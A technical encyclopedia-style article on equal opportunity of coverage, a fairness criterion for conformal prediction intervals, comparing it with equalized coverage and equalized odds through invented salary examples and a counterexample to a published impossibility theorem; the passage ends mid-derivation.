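# Equal opportunity of coverage: fair prediction intervals conditional on the true outcome

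## Prediction intervals, coverage and group fairness criteria

Equal opportunity of coverage is a fairness criterion for prediction intervals, the ranges that a statistical model gives in place of a single predicted number. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*. It requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the share whose interval contains that outcome does not depend on a characteristic such as sex or race. The criterion draws on earlier work on conformal prediction, a family of methods for building intervals that contain the truth at a guaranteed rate, and on fair classification, where the idea of comparing groups at a fixed true outcome originated.

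### Intervals, coverage and width

Our example is a model that predicts a person's salary from age, education, occupation and hours worked. Sex is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups to compare. Wang and colleagues also pair salary with sex in their first example, which uses the public dataset *Adult*. The salary figures below are invented.

For a person whose predicted salary is $52,000, a prediction interval might run from $37,000 to $67,000. X denotes the person's features, A their sex, Y their true salary and C(X) the interval. The interval covers the person if Y lies inside it, in which case the coverage indicator V is 1; otherwise V is 0. Marginal coverage is the share of the whole population with V = 1. Its target is 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means that 90% of true salaries should lie inside their intervals. Coverage is a property of a population, since any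 single person's interval either contains the salary or misses it.

High coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from zero to infinity covers everyone but is useless to a lender. The width of the interval, the distance between its two ends, therefore matters too. A good method reaches the target coverage with intervals as narrow as the data allow.

### Split conformal prediction

Prediction intervals tend to be too narrow when their margin is based on the model's errors on its own training data, because a model fits its training data better than it fits new people. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, describe a remedy called split conformal prediction, which measures the errors on people the model has never seen. The procedure has four steps and takes little compute.

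1. Split the labelled data at random into a training set and a calibration set, and fit the model on the training set alone.
2. Give each person in the calibration set a conformity score S, a number for how badly the true outcome fits the prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |Y − prediction|.
3. Sort the n calibration scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
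4. For a new person, put into the interval every salary whose score is at most q. With absolute errors, that is the prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose the calibration set has ten people, with absolute errors of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 40 thousand dollars, and the target coverage is 80%. Then (10 + 1) × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth smallest error is $15,000. A person with a predicted salary of $52,000 gets the interval from $37,000 to $67,000.

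The "+ 1" in step 3 counts the new person's error along with the ten old ones. If the new person is an ordinary draw from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks, so it is no larger than the ninth smallest old error with probability 9/11, or about 82%. Without the correction, the threshold would be the eighth smallest error, 12, and the coverage would be 8/11, or about 73%, which misses the target. Ten people are too few to support higher targets well. A 90% target requires the largest error, 40, as the threshold, which gives an interval from $12,000 to $92,000. A 95% target requires an eleventh old error, and because there are only ten, the threshold becomes infinite.

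The rank argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration people and the new person stays the same under any reordering of them. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. Calibrating on salaries from ten years ago and predicting today's violates it, because wages have risen and the new errors will tend to be larger. Under exchangeability, marginal coverage is at least 1 − α however wrong the salary model is and whatever distribution salaries follow. If no two scores tie, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Lei and colleagues point out that a more accurate model generally gives shorter intervals because its errors are smaller.

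The 1 − α in the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. A builder has only one set, and the coverage it gives is random, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. This coverage follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where n is the number of people in the calibration set and l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a 90% target, coverage typically falls between 0.88 and 0.92 with 1,000 people, and roughly between 0.84 and 0.96 with 100. The spread becomes important when the calibration set has to be split by group, because each group has fewer people.

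In the recipe above, a larger conformity score means a worse fit, despite the name. Some papers, including Vladimir Vovk's, use the opposite convention, so their inequalities are reversed.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Using the prediction plus or minus q gives everyone an interval of the same width, but salaries vary more in some jobs than in others. Clerks with the same training and experience probably earn similar amounts, while the salaries of sales managers with matching records may differ by a factor of three. A single width is therefore too wide for the clerks and too narrow for the managers.

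*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts from a different kind of model, quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile of the outcome for people with given features rather than the mean. The 95% quantile for a profile is the salary that 95% of people with that profile do not exceed. In training, each dollar by which the curve falls short of the true salary adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each dollar by which it overshoots adds 0.05, so the curve rises until about 95% of people lie below it. Fitting the 5% and 95% quantiles gives the lower and upper ends of a first interval, whose width varies with the person. This interval has no finite-sample coverage guarantee, and in the paper's experiments such intervals from neural networks could fall well short of the target coverage.

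The conformal step repairs this with a new score:

S = max(lower − y, y − upper)

Suppose the first interval runs from 40 to 60 thousand. A person who earns 68 thousand is 8 above the upper end, so S = 8. A person who earns 45 thousand is inside the interval, 5 from the nearer end, so S = −5. A positive score is the distance by which the interval missed the income, and a negative score shows how far inside the interval the income is. Steps 3 and 4 are unchanged, and the final interval runs from lower − q to upper + q. If q = 3, the interval widens to 37–63. If the quantile model's intervals were too wide, q is negative, and q = −2 narrows the interval to 42–58. The guarantee is the same as for split conformal prediction, because the rank argument doesn't depend on the form of the score.

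On simulated data whose spread varied strongly with the features, Romano and colleagues found that the quantile version of split conformal prediction gave much narrower intervals than the ordinary version. The average widths were 1.99 and 2.91, at nearly the same coverage (91.1% and 91.4%).

### Calibration within categories and equalized coverage

Prediction intervals can meet their marginal coverage target and still fail completely for a minority. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another, and the intervals always cover the first group and never the second. Marginal coverage is then 90%, which equals the target. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a milder example in which a method with a 5% error rate overall may err for 10% of men and 0% of women, so "both men and women can be unhappy" with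 the 5% figure.

Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee 1 − α coverage for every individual profile of features when features are continuous. A method that did so for every possible distribution would have to give infinitely long intervals most of the time at any profile that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Coverage within a limited number of categories is attainable by calibrating each category separately. With gender as the category, the method sorts the women's scores and takes a threshold for women, then does the same for men. If the thresholds are $12,000 for women and $19,000 for men, a predicted salary of $52,000 gives a woman the interval from $40,000 to $64,000 and a man the interval from $33,000 to $71,000. The error rate within each category is then at most α, provided the data are exchangeable.

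This is Mondrian conformal prediction. The name honors the Dutch painter Piet Mondrian, according to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), and goes back to a working paper by Vovk, Lindsay, Nouretdinov and Gammerman. The coverage target may differ between categories. Vovk allowed this because of spam filtering, where losing a real email does more harm than letting spam through.

A category may also depend on the true outcome, such as salary. Because a new person's salary is unknown, the procedure tests each candidate salary against the threshold for the category it would put the person in, and keeps the candidates that pass. If each outcome value is its own category, this gives label-conditional coverage, which is coverage of at least 1 − α at every value of the true outcome, with all groups pooled.

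Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, turned calibration by group into a fairness standard, which they called equalized coverage. Formally, they require

P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≥ 1 − α for every group a.

This definition only sets a minimum, so two groups could both satisfy it with different coverage rates. The method keeps those rates close. If a group has n people in the calibration set and no scores tie, its coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with 500 people per group the guaranteed rates differ by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. (These rates are again averages over calibration sets, and the rates from any one calibration set will vary more.) In practice, equalized coverage means that V is independent of A and that every group reaches the target.

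Their test case used a US survey of 15,656 people to predict how much each person used health services, on a logarithmic scale, with race as the sensitive attribute and a 90% coverage target. The figures are averages over 40 random splits of the data, and all four rows use one model fitted to everybody.

| Score and calibration | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Width, non-white | Width, white |
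|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, pooled | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Absolute error, by race | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Quantile score, pooled | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile score, by race | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

When all intervals had the same width, white people's outcomes fell outside them more often because their use of services was harder to predict. Calibration by race equalized coverage by widening the intervals for white people and narrowing them for the other groups. The quantile score (third row) came within about a percentage point of equal coverage without calibration by group, presumably because the quantile model had already learned whose outcomes vary more. No theorem guarantees this result, so it may not hold on other datasets.

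Equal coverage therefore came with unequal widths, which one may object is unfair in itself. Romano and colleagues reply that the difference is information a decision maker ought to see. A wider interval for one group may mean that the data contain too few of its members, or that the features suit another group better, and the remedy is then better data. Their method also needs each person's group membership, both to calibrate and to predict, and the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use that information. Thresholds also become erratic when a group has few people in the calibration set, as Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*.

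Equalized coverage compares groups without conditioning on the true outcome. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the *Adult* data, the intervals covered the true incomes of low-income women less often than those of low-income men. Researchers had encountered a similar problem in classification some years earlier.

### Fairness criteria for yes/no predictions

A lender might replace the salary model with a classifier that predicts only whether a person earns above some threshold, and grant loans to those with a "yes". Demographic parity, the simplest fairness criterion, requires the share of people who get a "yes" to be the same in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified men and unqualified women, as long as the share approved is the same for both, and this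 may happen without malice if the training data contain few women. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the share of people who earn above the threshold differs between groups.

Equalized odds and equal opportunity both condition on the true outcome Y. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the group A given Y. For a yes/no outcome, such as whether someone is a high earner, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate must each match across groups. The true-positive rate is the share of actual high earners who get a "yes", and the false-positive rate is the share of the others who get one. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the true-positive rates to match. It suits cases where one outcome is the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan in every group,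 and the criterion places no requirement on those who would default.

The three criteria come apart easily. Let 20% of women and 40% of men be high earners, and compare three invented classifiers.

| Classifier | "Yes" rate, women / men | True-positive rate, women / men | False-positive rate, women / men | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% / 30% | 90% / 60% | 15% / 10% | Demographic parity |
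| 2 | 24% / 38% | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | Equalized odds, and so equal opportunity |
| 3 | 20% / 44% | 80% / 80% | 5% / 20% | Equal opportunity only |

Classifier 1 predicts "yes" at the same rate for men and women, but it misses 40% of high-earning men and 10% of high-earning women. Classifier 2 has equal "yes" rates for men and women with the same true outcome, and it predicts "yes" for a larger share of men overall because a larger share of men are high earners. A perfect classifier predicts "yes" for 100% of high earners and 0% of everyone else in both groups, so it always satisfies equalized odds. Here, though, it would break demographic parity, because it would predict "yes" for 20% of women and 40% of men.

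An auditor can check any of these criteria using only each person's prediction, group and true outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and show that two situations that most people would see as very different in fairness can produce identical statistics, so no test of this kind can distinguish them.

The definition of equalized odds applies to continuous outcomes such as salary as well as to yes/no outcomes, and it extends to intervals by replacing the prediction with the coverage indicator V. Equalized coverage, which requires V to be independent of A, then has the form of demographic parity, while equal opportunity of coverage, which requires V to be independent of A given Y, has the form of equalized odds.

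## What equal opportunity of coverage requires and how it differs from equalized odds

Wang and colleagues define equal opportunity of coverage (EOC) by two conditions, and a method must meet both:

1. P(V = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(V = 1 | Y = y) for every group a and every outcome y.
2. P(V = 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The first condition means that V is independent of A given Y. For example, if the intervals contain $30,000 for 84% of the women who truly earn that amount, they must also contain it for 84% of the men who do. The shares for women and men must also match at every other salary. The second condition is the usual marginal coverage target.

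Independence alone does not set a level of coverage. Intervals that missed everyone would satisfy it, because V would be 0 for both women and men. The marginal target sets a level for the population, but not for any one group or salary. So coverage of 84% at $30,000 is acceptable under a 90% target, as long as higher coverage at other salaries brings the overall rate up to 90%.

Few people earn exactly $30,000, so nobody can check the independence condition one salary at a time. Wang and colleagues approximate it by comparing the groups' coverage within outcome bins, such as all salaries between $25,000 and $35,000. If coverage rises with salary inside the bin and the women in it earn less on average than the men, the women's coverage in the bin will be lower even when the two groups have equal coverage at each exact salary.

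### Why the name is "equal opportunity"

Wang and colleagues point out that EOC has the form of equalized odds. They named it after equal opportunity, the weaker of the two classification criteria, because V equals 1 whenever the interval contains the true outcome, even if it also contains false ones. For someone who earns $50,000, the interval from $49,000 to $51,000 and the interval from zero to infinity both give V = 1.

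V records whether the prediction was right but omits most of what the prediction was. This makes no difference for a classifier that gives a single yes/no answer, which can be treated as a set containing one label. Among high earners, V = 1 means the answer was "yes", so equal coverage means equal true-positive rates. Among everyone else, V = 1 means the answer was "no", so equal coverage means equal false-positive rates. For such a classifier, independence of V and A given Y is therefore equivalent to equalized odds.

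The two criteria can differ when a set may contain both labels. A low earner whose set is {no} and a low earner whose set is {no, yes} both have V = 1. If the second kind of set is common among women and rare among men, the coverage indicator doesn't reflect that difference.

### True and false inclusion rates

Two rates make the difference exact. For a candidate label y, a prediction set C and a group a:

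- The true inclusion rate is P(y ∈ C | Y = y, A = a), the share of people with label y whose set contains y.
- The false inclusion rate is P(y ∈ C | Y ≠ y, A = a), the share of people with some other label whose set contains y anyway.

When Y = y, "the set contains y" and "V = 1" are the same event, so the true inclusion rate is the coverage at y. EOC requires this rate to be equal across groups for every y. Equalized odds also requires equal false inclusion rates, which EOC does not constrain.

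Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, arrived at the same rates from the side of classification. They took the standard fairness criteria for classifiers with several labels and replaced the event "the predicted label is y" with "the set contains y". A follow-up by the same group, Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues (2025), in *FedCF*, writes out the resulting definitions:

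| Criterion | Quantity that must be close across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(y ∈ C given A = a) |
| Equal opportunity | P(y ∈ C given Y = y, A = a), the true inclusion rate |
| Predictive equality | P(y ∈ C given Y ≠ y, A = a), the false inclusion rate |

Vadlamani and colleagues define equalized odds as equal opportunity and predictive equality together. Their equal opportunity thus constrains the same quantity as EOC, and they describe the work of Wang and colleagues as a special case of their framework. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also classifies EOC as equal opportunity applied to prediction sets.

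The definition used by Vadlamani and colleagues still differs from EOC in two ways. It allows a gap between groups up to a tolerance c, whereas EOC requires exact equality, and it compares groups only on labels that the user has marked as advantaged, such as an approved loan. Marking every label as advantaged and letting c shrink to zero recovers the independence condition of EOC. If a high salary were the only advantaged outcome, equal opportunity in the sense of Hardt and colleagues would place no requirement on low earners. A model could then overestimate the salaries of poor women far more often than those of poor men, and a lender might offer those women loans that they can't repay. EOC rules out the unequal coverage behind this because it also compares groups at low salaries.

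With three or more labels, the false inclusion rate for a label y can differ between groups even when people with the same true label are treated identically, because the rate pools everyone whose label is not y. Suppose the labels are low, middle and high salary, and the prediction sets treat women and men with the same true label identically. The sets contain "high" for 10% of low earners and 50% of middle earners. If two thirds of the women below the high bracket are low earners, against one third of the men, the false inclusion rate for "high" is 23% for women and 37% for men. Predictive equality therefore fails, although equalized odds holds in the original sense of Hardt and colleagues, with the whole set as the prediction.

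An auditor can avoid this artefact by computing the rate separately for each true label, for example by measuring how often the sets of low earners contain "high" and how often the sets of middle earners do. This separation is essential in regression. Almost no one earns exactly $50,000, so the pooled rate for that value is effectively the share of a group whose intervals contain $50,000, which is what demographic parity compares.

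### Equal coverage with unequal sets

Suppose a model sorts people into the same three salary labels and predicts women's salaries less well because the training data include few women. The figures are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True inclusion rate, at every label | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that each wrong label enters the set | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Average set size | 0.90 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.3 | 0.90 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.4 |

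Coverage is 90% for both sexes at every label, so EOC holds with α = 0.1. Equalized odds fails because wrong labels enter women's sets almost four times as often as men's. A typical man's set narrows his salary to nearly a single bracket, while a typical woman's set excludes at most one bracket.

This difference can affect decisions. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose set contains "low". The sets of 20% of high-earning men and 75% of high-earning women wrongly include that label, so 80% of these men and 25% of these women get the loan they deserve. Among low earners, the lender refuses 90% of both men and women. The sets satisfy equal opportunity of coverage, but approval rates among deserving applicants differ by 55 percentage points, which violates equal opportunity in its original sense.

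Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tilted Mondrian* that sets of two labels and sets of eight can both be valid at the same coverage level, yet leave a reviewer with very different amounts of work. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe a method with 90% coverage in every group that gives one group compact sets and another much larger ones. They would call the method procedurally fair, but its results may still be unfair if the compact sets improve decisions about the first group more than the large sets improve decisions about the second.

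This doesn't mean EOC should constrain the wrong labels too. If the model can't be improved, there are only two ways to make the false inclusion rates match. One is to add wrong labels to men's sets until they also average 2.4 labels, which makes the predictions for men worse and those for women no better. The other is to remove labels from women's sets, which lowers women's coverage. Hardt and colleagues argue, however, that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. EOC gives a weaker incentive, since a lender can leave women's sets at an average of 2.4 labels indefinitely without violating it.

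Extra width in an interval corresponds to extra labels in a prediction set. Intervals for people who earn $50,000 might cover 90% of both men and women, but average $20,000 wide for the men and $45,000 wide for the women. EOC permits this. Equalized odds, applied to the whole interval, would not, because it would require people with the same true salary to have the same distribution of intervals regardless of sex. Wang and colleagues treat such differences in width as information. When coverage is equal at a given outcome, wider intervals for one group indicate that the model's predictions are less certain for that group. If coverage were unequal, the intervals might be wider only because they cover more of the group's members.

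### Equally poor coverage

EOC also permits coverage to vary across outcomes. For example, if the population is divided into tenths by salary, the intervals could cover 95% of people in each of the upper nine tenths but only 45% in the lowest. Marginal coverage would be (9 × 95% + 45%) / 10 = 90%. If women and men have the same coverage at each salary, both conditions hold, although the intervals miss more than half of the lowest-paid tenth. Most of these misses are probably overestimates, since models' predictions for extreme outcomes tend to be too close to the middle. If a larger share of women than men are in the lowest tenth, women's overall coverage will be lower, so EOC can conflict with equalized coverage.

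Wang and colleagues deliberately allow this variation. Extreme salaries are hard to predict, and they argue that high coverage at such values is likely to require intervals too wide to guide a decision. Their experiment on the *Adult* data supports this concern. They adapted to regression a method that aims for the same high coverage in every outcome bin, and its intervals were about $160,000 wide on average, compared with about $94,000 for conformalized quantile regression with pooled calibration. Marginal coverage was nearly the same, at 90.5% and 90.0% respectively. The $66,000 difference is large for a salary, but its size is specific to this dataset and to an adaptation of a method designed for classification.

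Whether 45% coverage of the poorest tenth is acceptable depends on the use. In a study of typical earnings, it may do little harm. In lending or benefits, low earners may be the people for whom an error matters most, and covering poor women and poor men equally badly does little for either group. A builder who wants to prevent such low coverage must separately require a minimum bin coverage level (β) for the bins that matter. Wang and colleagues note that their method can accommodate this by fixing the level in chosen bins and adjusting the others.

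### One interval for everyone

An extreme case shows how weak the two conditions are. Suppose 5% of people earn less than $15,000, 5% earn more than $150,000, and everyone is given the interval from $15,000 to $150,000 regardless of their features. V is then 1 for those who earn between these amounts and 0 for the rest. Because the true salary Y completely determines V, V is exactly independent of sex, A, given Y. Marginal coverage is 90%, so EOC holds, even though the interval covers everyone in the middle 90% and nobody in either tail.

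This constant interval also satisfies equalized odds, because it is the same for everyone. Hardt and colleagues remark that a classifier that always gives the same answer trivially meets their criterion, and that the goal is a good predictor among those that meet it. The same applies here, since the constant interval is $135,000 wide and a model with useful features should be able to produce narrower intervals.

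Average width is not a sufficient safeguard, however, because the narrowest intervals that reach 90% marginal coverage often miss the people who are hardest to cover, as the constant interval does. The method of Wang and colleagues chooses the bin coverage levels that minimize average width, so it too shifts coverage away from bins where an extra percentage point adds a lot of width, though the levels remain equal across groups. Anyone judging a method by EOC should therefore look at the coverage in each outcome bin as well as the gap between groups, because the gap is also zero when a bin has no coverage in any group.

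### Guarantees at every outcome and in every cell

Label-conditional coverage addresses the problem of neglected outcomes directly. In symbols, it requires

P(V = 1 | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every outcome y.

A stricter guarantee applies the same minimum to every combination of group and outcome:

P(V = 1 | A = a, Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every group a and outcome y.

When outcomes are grouped into bins, this is a guarantee for every cell, where a cell is the people in one group whose outcomes fall in one bin.

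Four invented coverage patterns show how these guarantees relate to EOC. The salary bins are equal in size, each is half women and half men, and the target coverage is 90%. For simplicity, equal coverage between women and men within each bin counts as satisfying EOC.

| Pattern | Low salary, women / men | Middle salary, women / men | High salary, women / men | EOC | Label-conditional coverage | 90% in every cell |
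|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% / 74% | 98% / 98% | 98% / 98% | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 82% / 98% | 90% / 90% | 98% / 82% | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | 90% / 99% | 90% / 99% | 90% / 99% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EOC and label-conditional coverage are independent requirements, so neither implies the other. In pattern 1, coverage is equal for both sexes but low for low earners. In pattern 2, each bin averages 90% coverage, but one sex is above that level and the other is below it. Guaranteeing coverage in every cell rules out both patterns. It still doesn't imply EOC, because it sets only a minimum and coverage can differ between the sexes above it, as in pattern 3.

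In practice, calibration limits how far coverage can exceed the minimum. When each cell has its own threshold, the upper bound on coverage from calibration by group holds in every cell. With 125 people in each cell, the guaranteed rates differ by at most 0.8 percentage points, so the result is close to pattern 4. However, this requires a large calibration set. Twenty salary bins and two sexes make 40 cells, which would need 5,000 people in total.

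Label-conditional coverage needs less data because it pools the groups, but rare outcomes are still a problem. The standard procedure, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out for categorical outcomes, gives each label its own threshold. At a 90% target, a label with fewer than nine people in the calibration data gets an infinite threshold, so it is included in every prediction set, however badly it fits the person. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) warns that such sets can be uninformative.

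*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the exact procedure is infeasible for continuous outcomes because it would need a threshold for each of infinitely many values. Grouping outcomes into bins makes it workable. The paper on *pintervals* (2026), an R package for prediction intervals, reports simulations with four bins of roughly equal numbers of people. Calibrating within each bin brought coverage closer to the target in every bin than standard conformal prediction did, and closer than parametric and bootstrap intervals did.

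One proposed compromise is macro-coverage, which *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) defines as the unweighted average of the coverage rates of all labels. Every label counts equally, so ignoring a rare label lowers macro-coverage as much as ignoring a common one, whereas it barely lowers marginal coverage. Macro-coverage would not help the poorest tenth in the earlier example, because it equals marginal coverage when the bins are the same size. Coverage of 45% in one bin and 95% in the other nine still averages 90%.

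Even the strictest of these guarantees does not ensure that the intervals are useful. A method could give each person, at random, the interval from zero to infinity with probability 0.9 and an empty interval otherwise. Coverage would then be exactly 90% in every cell, however the groups and bins are defined, but the intervals would contain no information about anyone's salary.

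## Choosing between equal coverage overall and equal coverage at each outcome

Wang and colleagues motivate EOC by showing a shortcoming of equalized coverage on real data. They calibrated intervals for the *Adult* data separately for men and women, which gave both sexes overall coverage of about 90%. They then sorted the test data by true salary into ten bins of equal size. In the lowest bin, the intervals covered about 65% of the men but only 55% of the women. Among high earners, coverage was lower for men than for women.

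Calibration by group can give men and women equal overall coverage and still leave a ten-point gap among the poorest, because it gives each sex a single threshold. No model fits all salaries equally well, so conformity scores vary with salary. A threshold that suits women on average is too small at some salaries and larger than necessary at others, and the resulting undercoverage and overcoverage cancel out in the women's overall rate. The same happens for men, but in a different pattern across salaries.

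Calibration by sex didn't cause the gap, however. In the same experiments, coverage for men and women differed by an average of 5.0 percentage points per salary bin under both pooled calibration and calibration by sex, so equalized coverage doesn't address the problem. Coverage in the bottom bin is also low for both sexes, and EOC alone wouldn't raise it, since 60% for each sex would satisfy EOC there.

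### Widths are comparable only at equal coverage

A second argument for EOC is that unequal coverage can make interval width a misleading measure of uncertainty. In the *Adult* data, low-earning men had wider intervals than low-earning women. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra width may only reflect the men's higher coverage, so an analyst could be wrong to infer that the model was less certain about the men.

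For example, suppose the model's errors for low earners follow the same normal distribution for both sexes, with mean zero and a standard deviation of $20,000. The intervals must then be about $37,400 wide to cover 65% of the men and about $30,200 wide to cover 55% of the women. The men's intervals are 24% wider, although the model's errors are equally spread for both sexes. If coverage were 60% for both, the widths would be equal, and a difference in width would appear only if the errors differed between the sexes.

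Equal coverage doesn't reveal what kind of errors the model makes. If the model overestimates every low-earning woman's salary by exactly $30,000, symmetric intervals must extend at least $30,000 on each side of the prediction to cover any of these women. The intervals will be very wide, even though a simple correction to the model would remove the error. An auditor can therefore tell from wide intervals at equal coverage which group the model serves worse, but has to examine the errors to find out why.

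Comparable interval widths matter most to someone who acts on them. Wang and colleagues mention active learning, in which a developer collects the true outcomes of people whose predictions are most uncertain and uses them for further training. If width partly reflects unequal coverage, the developer will collect too much data on one group.

They generally advise giving EOC priority when some outcomes matter more than others, for example when the decision is mainly about low earners. They name bank loans and taxation as areas where unequal coverage at a given salary could make risk assessments unfair.

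### What equalized coverage offers

Equalized coverage is easier to apply to a new applicant, an advantage the *Adult* example doesn't show. A lender reading an interval may know the applicant's sex but doesn't know her true salary. Under equalized coverage, the lender can say that the intervals contain the true salary for 90% of women and 90% of men. Under EOC, the statement might be that the intervals contain the true salary for 84% of people who earn $30,000, which the lender can't apply to an applicant without already knowing what she earns. An auditor reviewing old cases with known salaries can use both statements.

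Romano and colleagues had the first kind of reader in mind. One of their examples is a college admissions office that wants to predict applicants' later grades. They propose giving the office a range for each student that contains the actual grade equally often in every group. Comparing widths also works here, because overall coverage is equal and the groups are compared as wholes. They even call equal widths at equal coverage a landmark of truly fair treatment. Under EOC, overall coverage may differ between groups, and then comparing the average widths for women and men is misleading in the way described above.

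They also have a reservation about criteria that condition on the outcome. Tay-Sachs disease is about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in other infants. One would expect a good model to detect a smaller share of the cases in the low-risk population, because the same evidence points less strongly to the disease there. Forcing the detection rates to match would conflict with accurate prediction in each group. The objection also applies to EOC, which would require the prediction sets to include "disease" for the same share of affected infants in both populations. Reaching a high share in the low-risk population would require including "disease" in the sets of many healthy infants too.

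Researchers still use equalized coverage partly because it can be achieved. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes it as a pragmatic compromise for groups chosen in advance.

### The mutual exclusivity theorem

Wang and colleagues would prefer to satisfy both criteria, but they state a theorem showing that this is usually impossible. Equalized coverage and EOC cannot both hold if the outcome Y is dependent on both the group A and coverage V. When Y is salary and A is sex, Y and A are dependent wherever men and women have different salary distributions. Y and V are dependent whenever coverage varies with salary, as it tends to when whoever builds the intervals keeps them narrow.

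With only two outcomes, low and high salary, the theorem is correct and the proof is short. Under EOC, every group has the same coverage c<sub>L</sub> among low earners and the same coverage c<sub>H</sub> among high earners. If a share p<sub>a</sub> of group a are low earners, the group's overall coverage is

p<sub>a</sub> c<sub>L</sub> + (1 − p<sub>a</sub>) c<sub>H</sub> = c<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>a</sub> (c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub>).

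Subtracting the same expression for group b gives the difference in overall coverage:

(p<sub>b</sub> − p<sub>a</sub>)(c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub>).

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either the two groups have the same share of low earners or low and high earners have the same coverage. For this to hold for every pair of groups, either A or V must be independent of Y, and the theorem assumes that neither is.

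For example, let coverage be 80% for low earners and 95% for high earners, and let 60% of women and 30% of men be low earners. Overall coverage is then

- women: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 86.0%
- men: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 90.5%.

The 4.5-point gap is the 30-point difference in the share of low earners times the 15-point difference in coverage. A builder could close it by raising the coverage of low-earning women to 87.5%, which would bring women's overall coverage to 90.5%. But low-earning men would still be at 80%, so EOC would fail.

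### Why the theorem fails for three or more outcomes

A similar theorem holds for classification. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) prove that a score for a binary outcome cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds if the outcome depends on the group and the score depends on the outcome. Their proof is essentially the one above, with a general score in place of V. They note that the claim is false when the outcome can take more than two values. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, repeats the result, also for binary outcomes.

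Wang and colleagues state their version without the restriction and apply it to regression, where the outcome is continuous. Their one-line proof is that if V is independent of A, both overall and given Y, then A is independent of Y or V is independent of Y. This inference uses a rule called weak transitivity, which is valid for some kinds of distribution. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) names two, Gaussian distributions and those in which every variable is binary. Neither applies to prediction intervals for salaries, because salary isn't binary and a coverage indicator, which is always 0 or 1, can't be Gaussian.

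*Separable and Transitive Graphoids* (Geiger and Heckerman, 2013) gives a small counterexample to the inference. Someone tosses two fair coins and writes both results on a slip of paper. The coins are independent, and they are also independent given the slip, because the slip already shows both results. Yet each coin is dependent on the slip. If V is the first coin, A the second and Y the slip, both premises of the theorem and both independence conditions hold. The proof for two outcomes doesn't apply because the slip has four possible values.

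Three outcomes are already enough, and the coverage rates can be realistic ones. The following shares and rates are invented.

| Salary | Share of women | Share of men | Coverage, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| High | 20% | 30% | 85% |

Overall coverage is

- women: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 90.5%
- men: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 90.5%.

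Salary depends on sex, and coverage depends on salary, so the premises of the theorem hold. Women and men have equal coverage at each salary level, and marginal coverage is above 90%, so EOC holds. Equalized coverage also holds. The same numbers are a counterexample to the theorem for regression if "low", "middle" and "high" are ranges of a continuous salary and coverage is constant within each range.

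### The correct condition

To find out when the two criteria are compatible, start from EOC and write c(y) for the coverage at outcome y, which is the same in every group. The overall coverage of a group is the average of c(y), weighted by how common each outcome is in that group. Two groups a and b therefore have equal overall coverage exactly when

Σ<sub>y</sub> c(y) [P(Y = y | A = a) − P(Y = y | A = b)] = 0.

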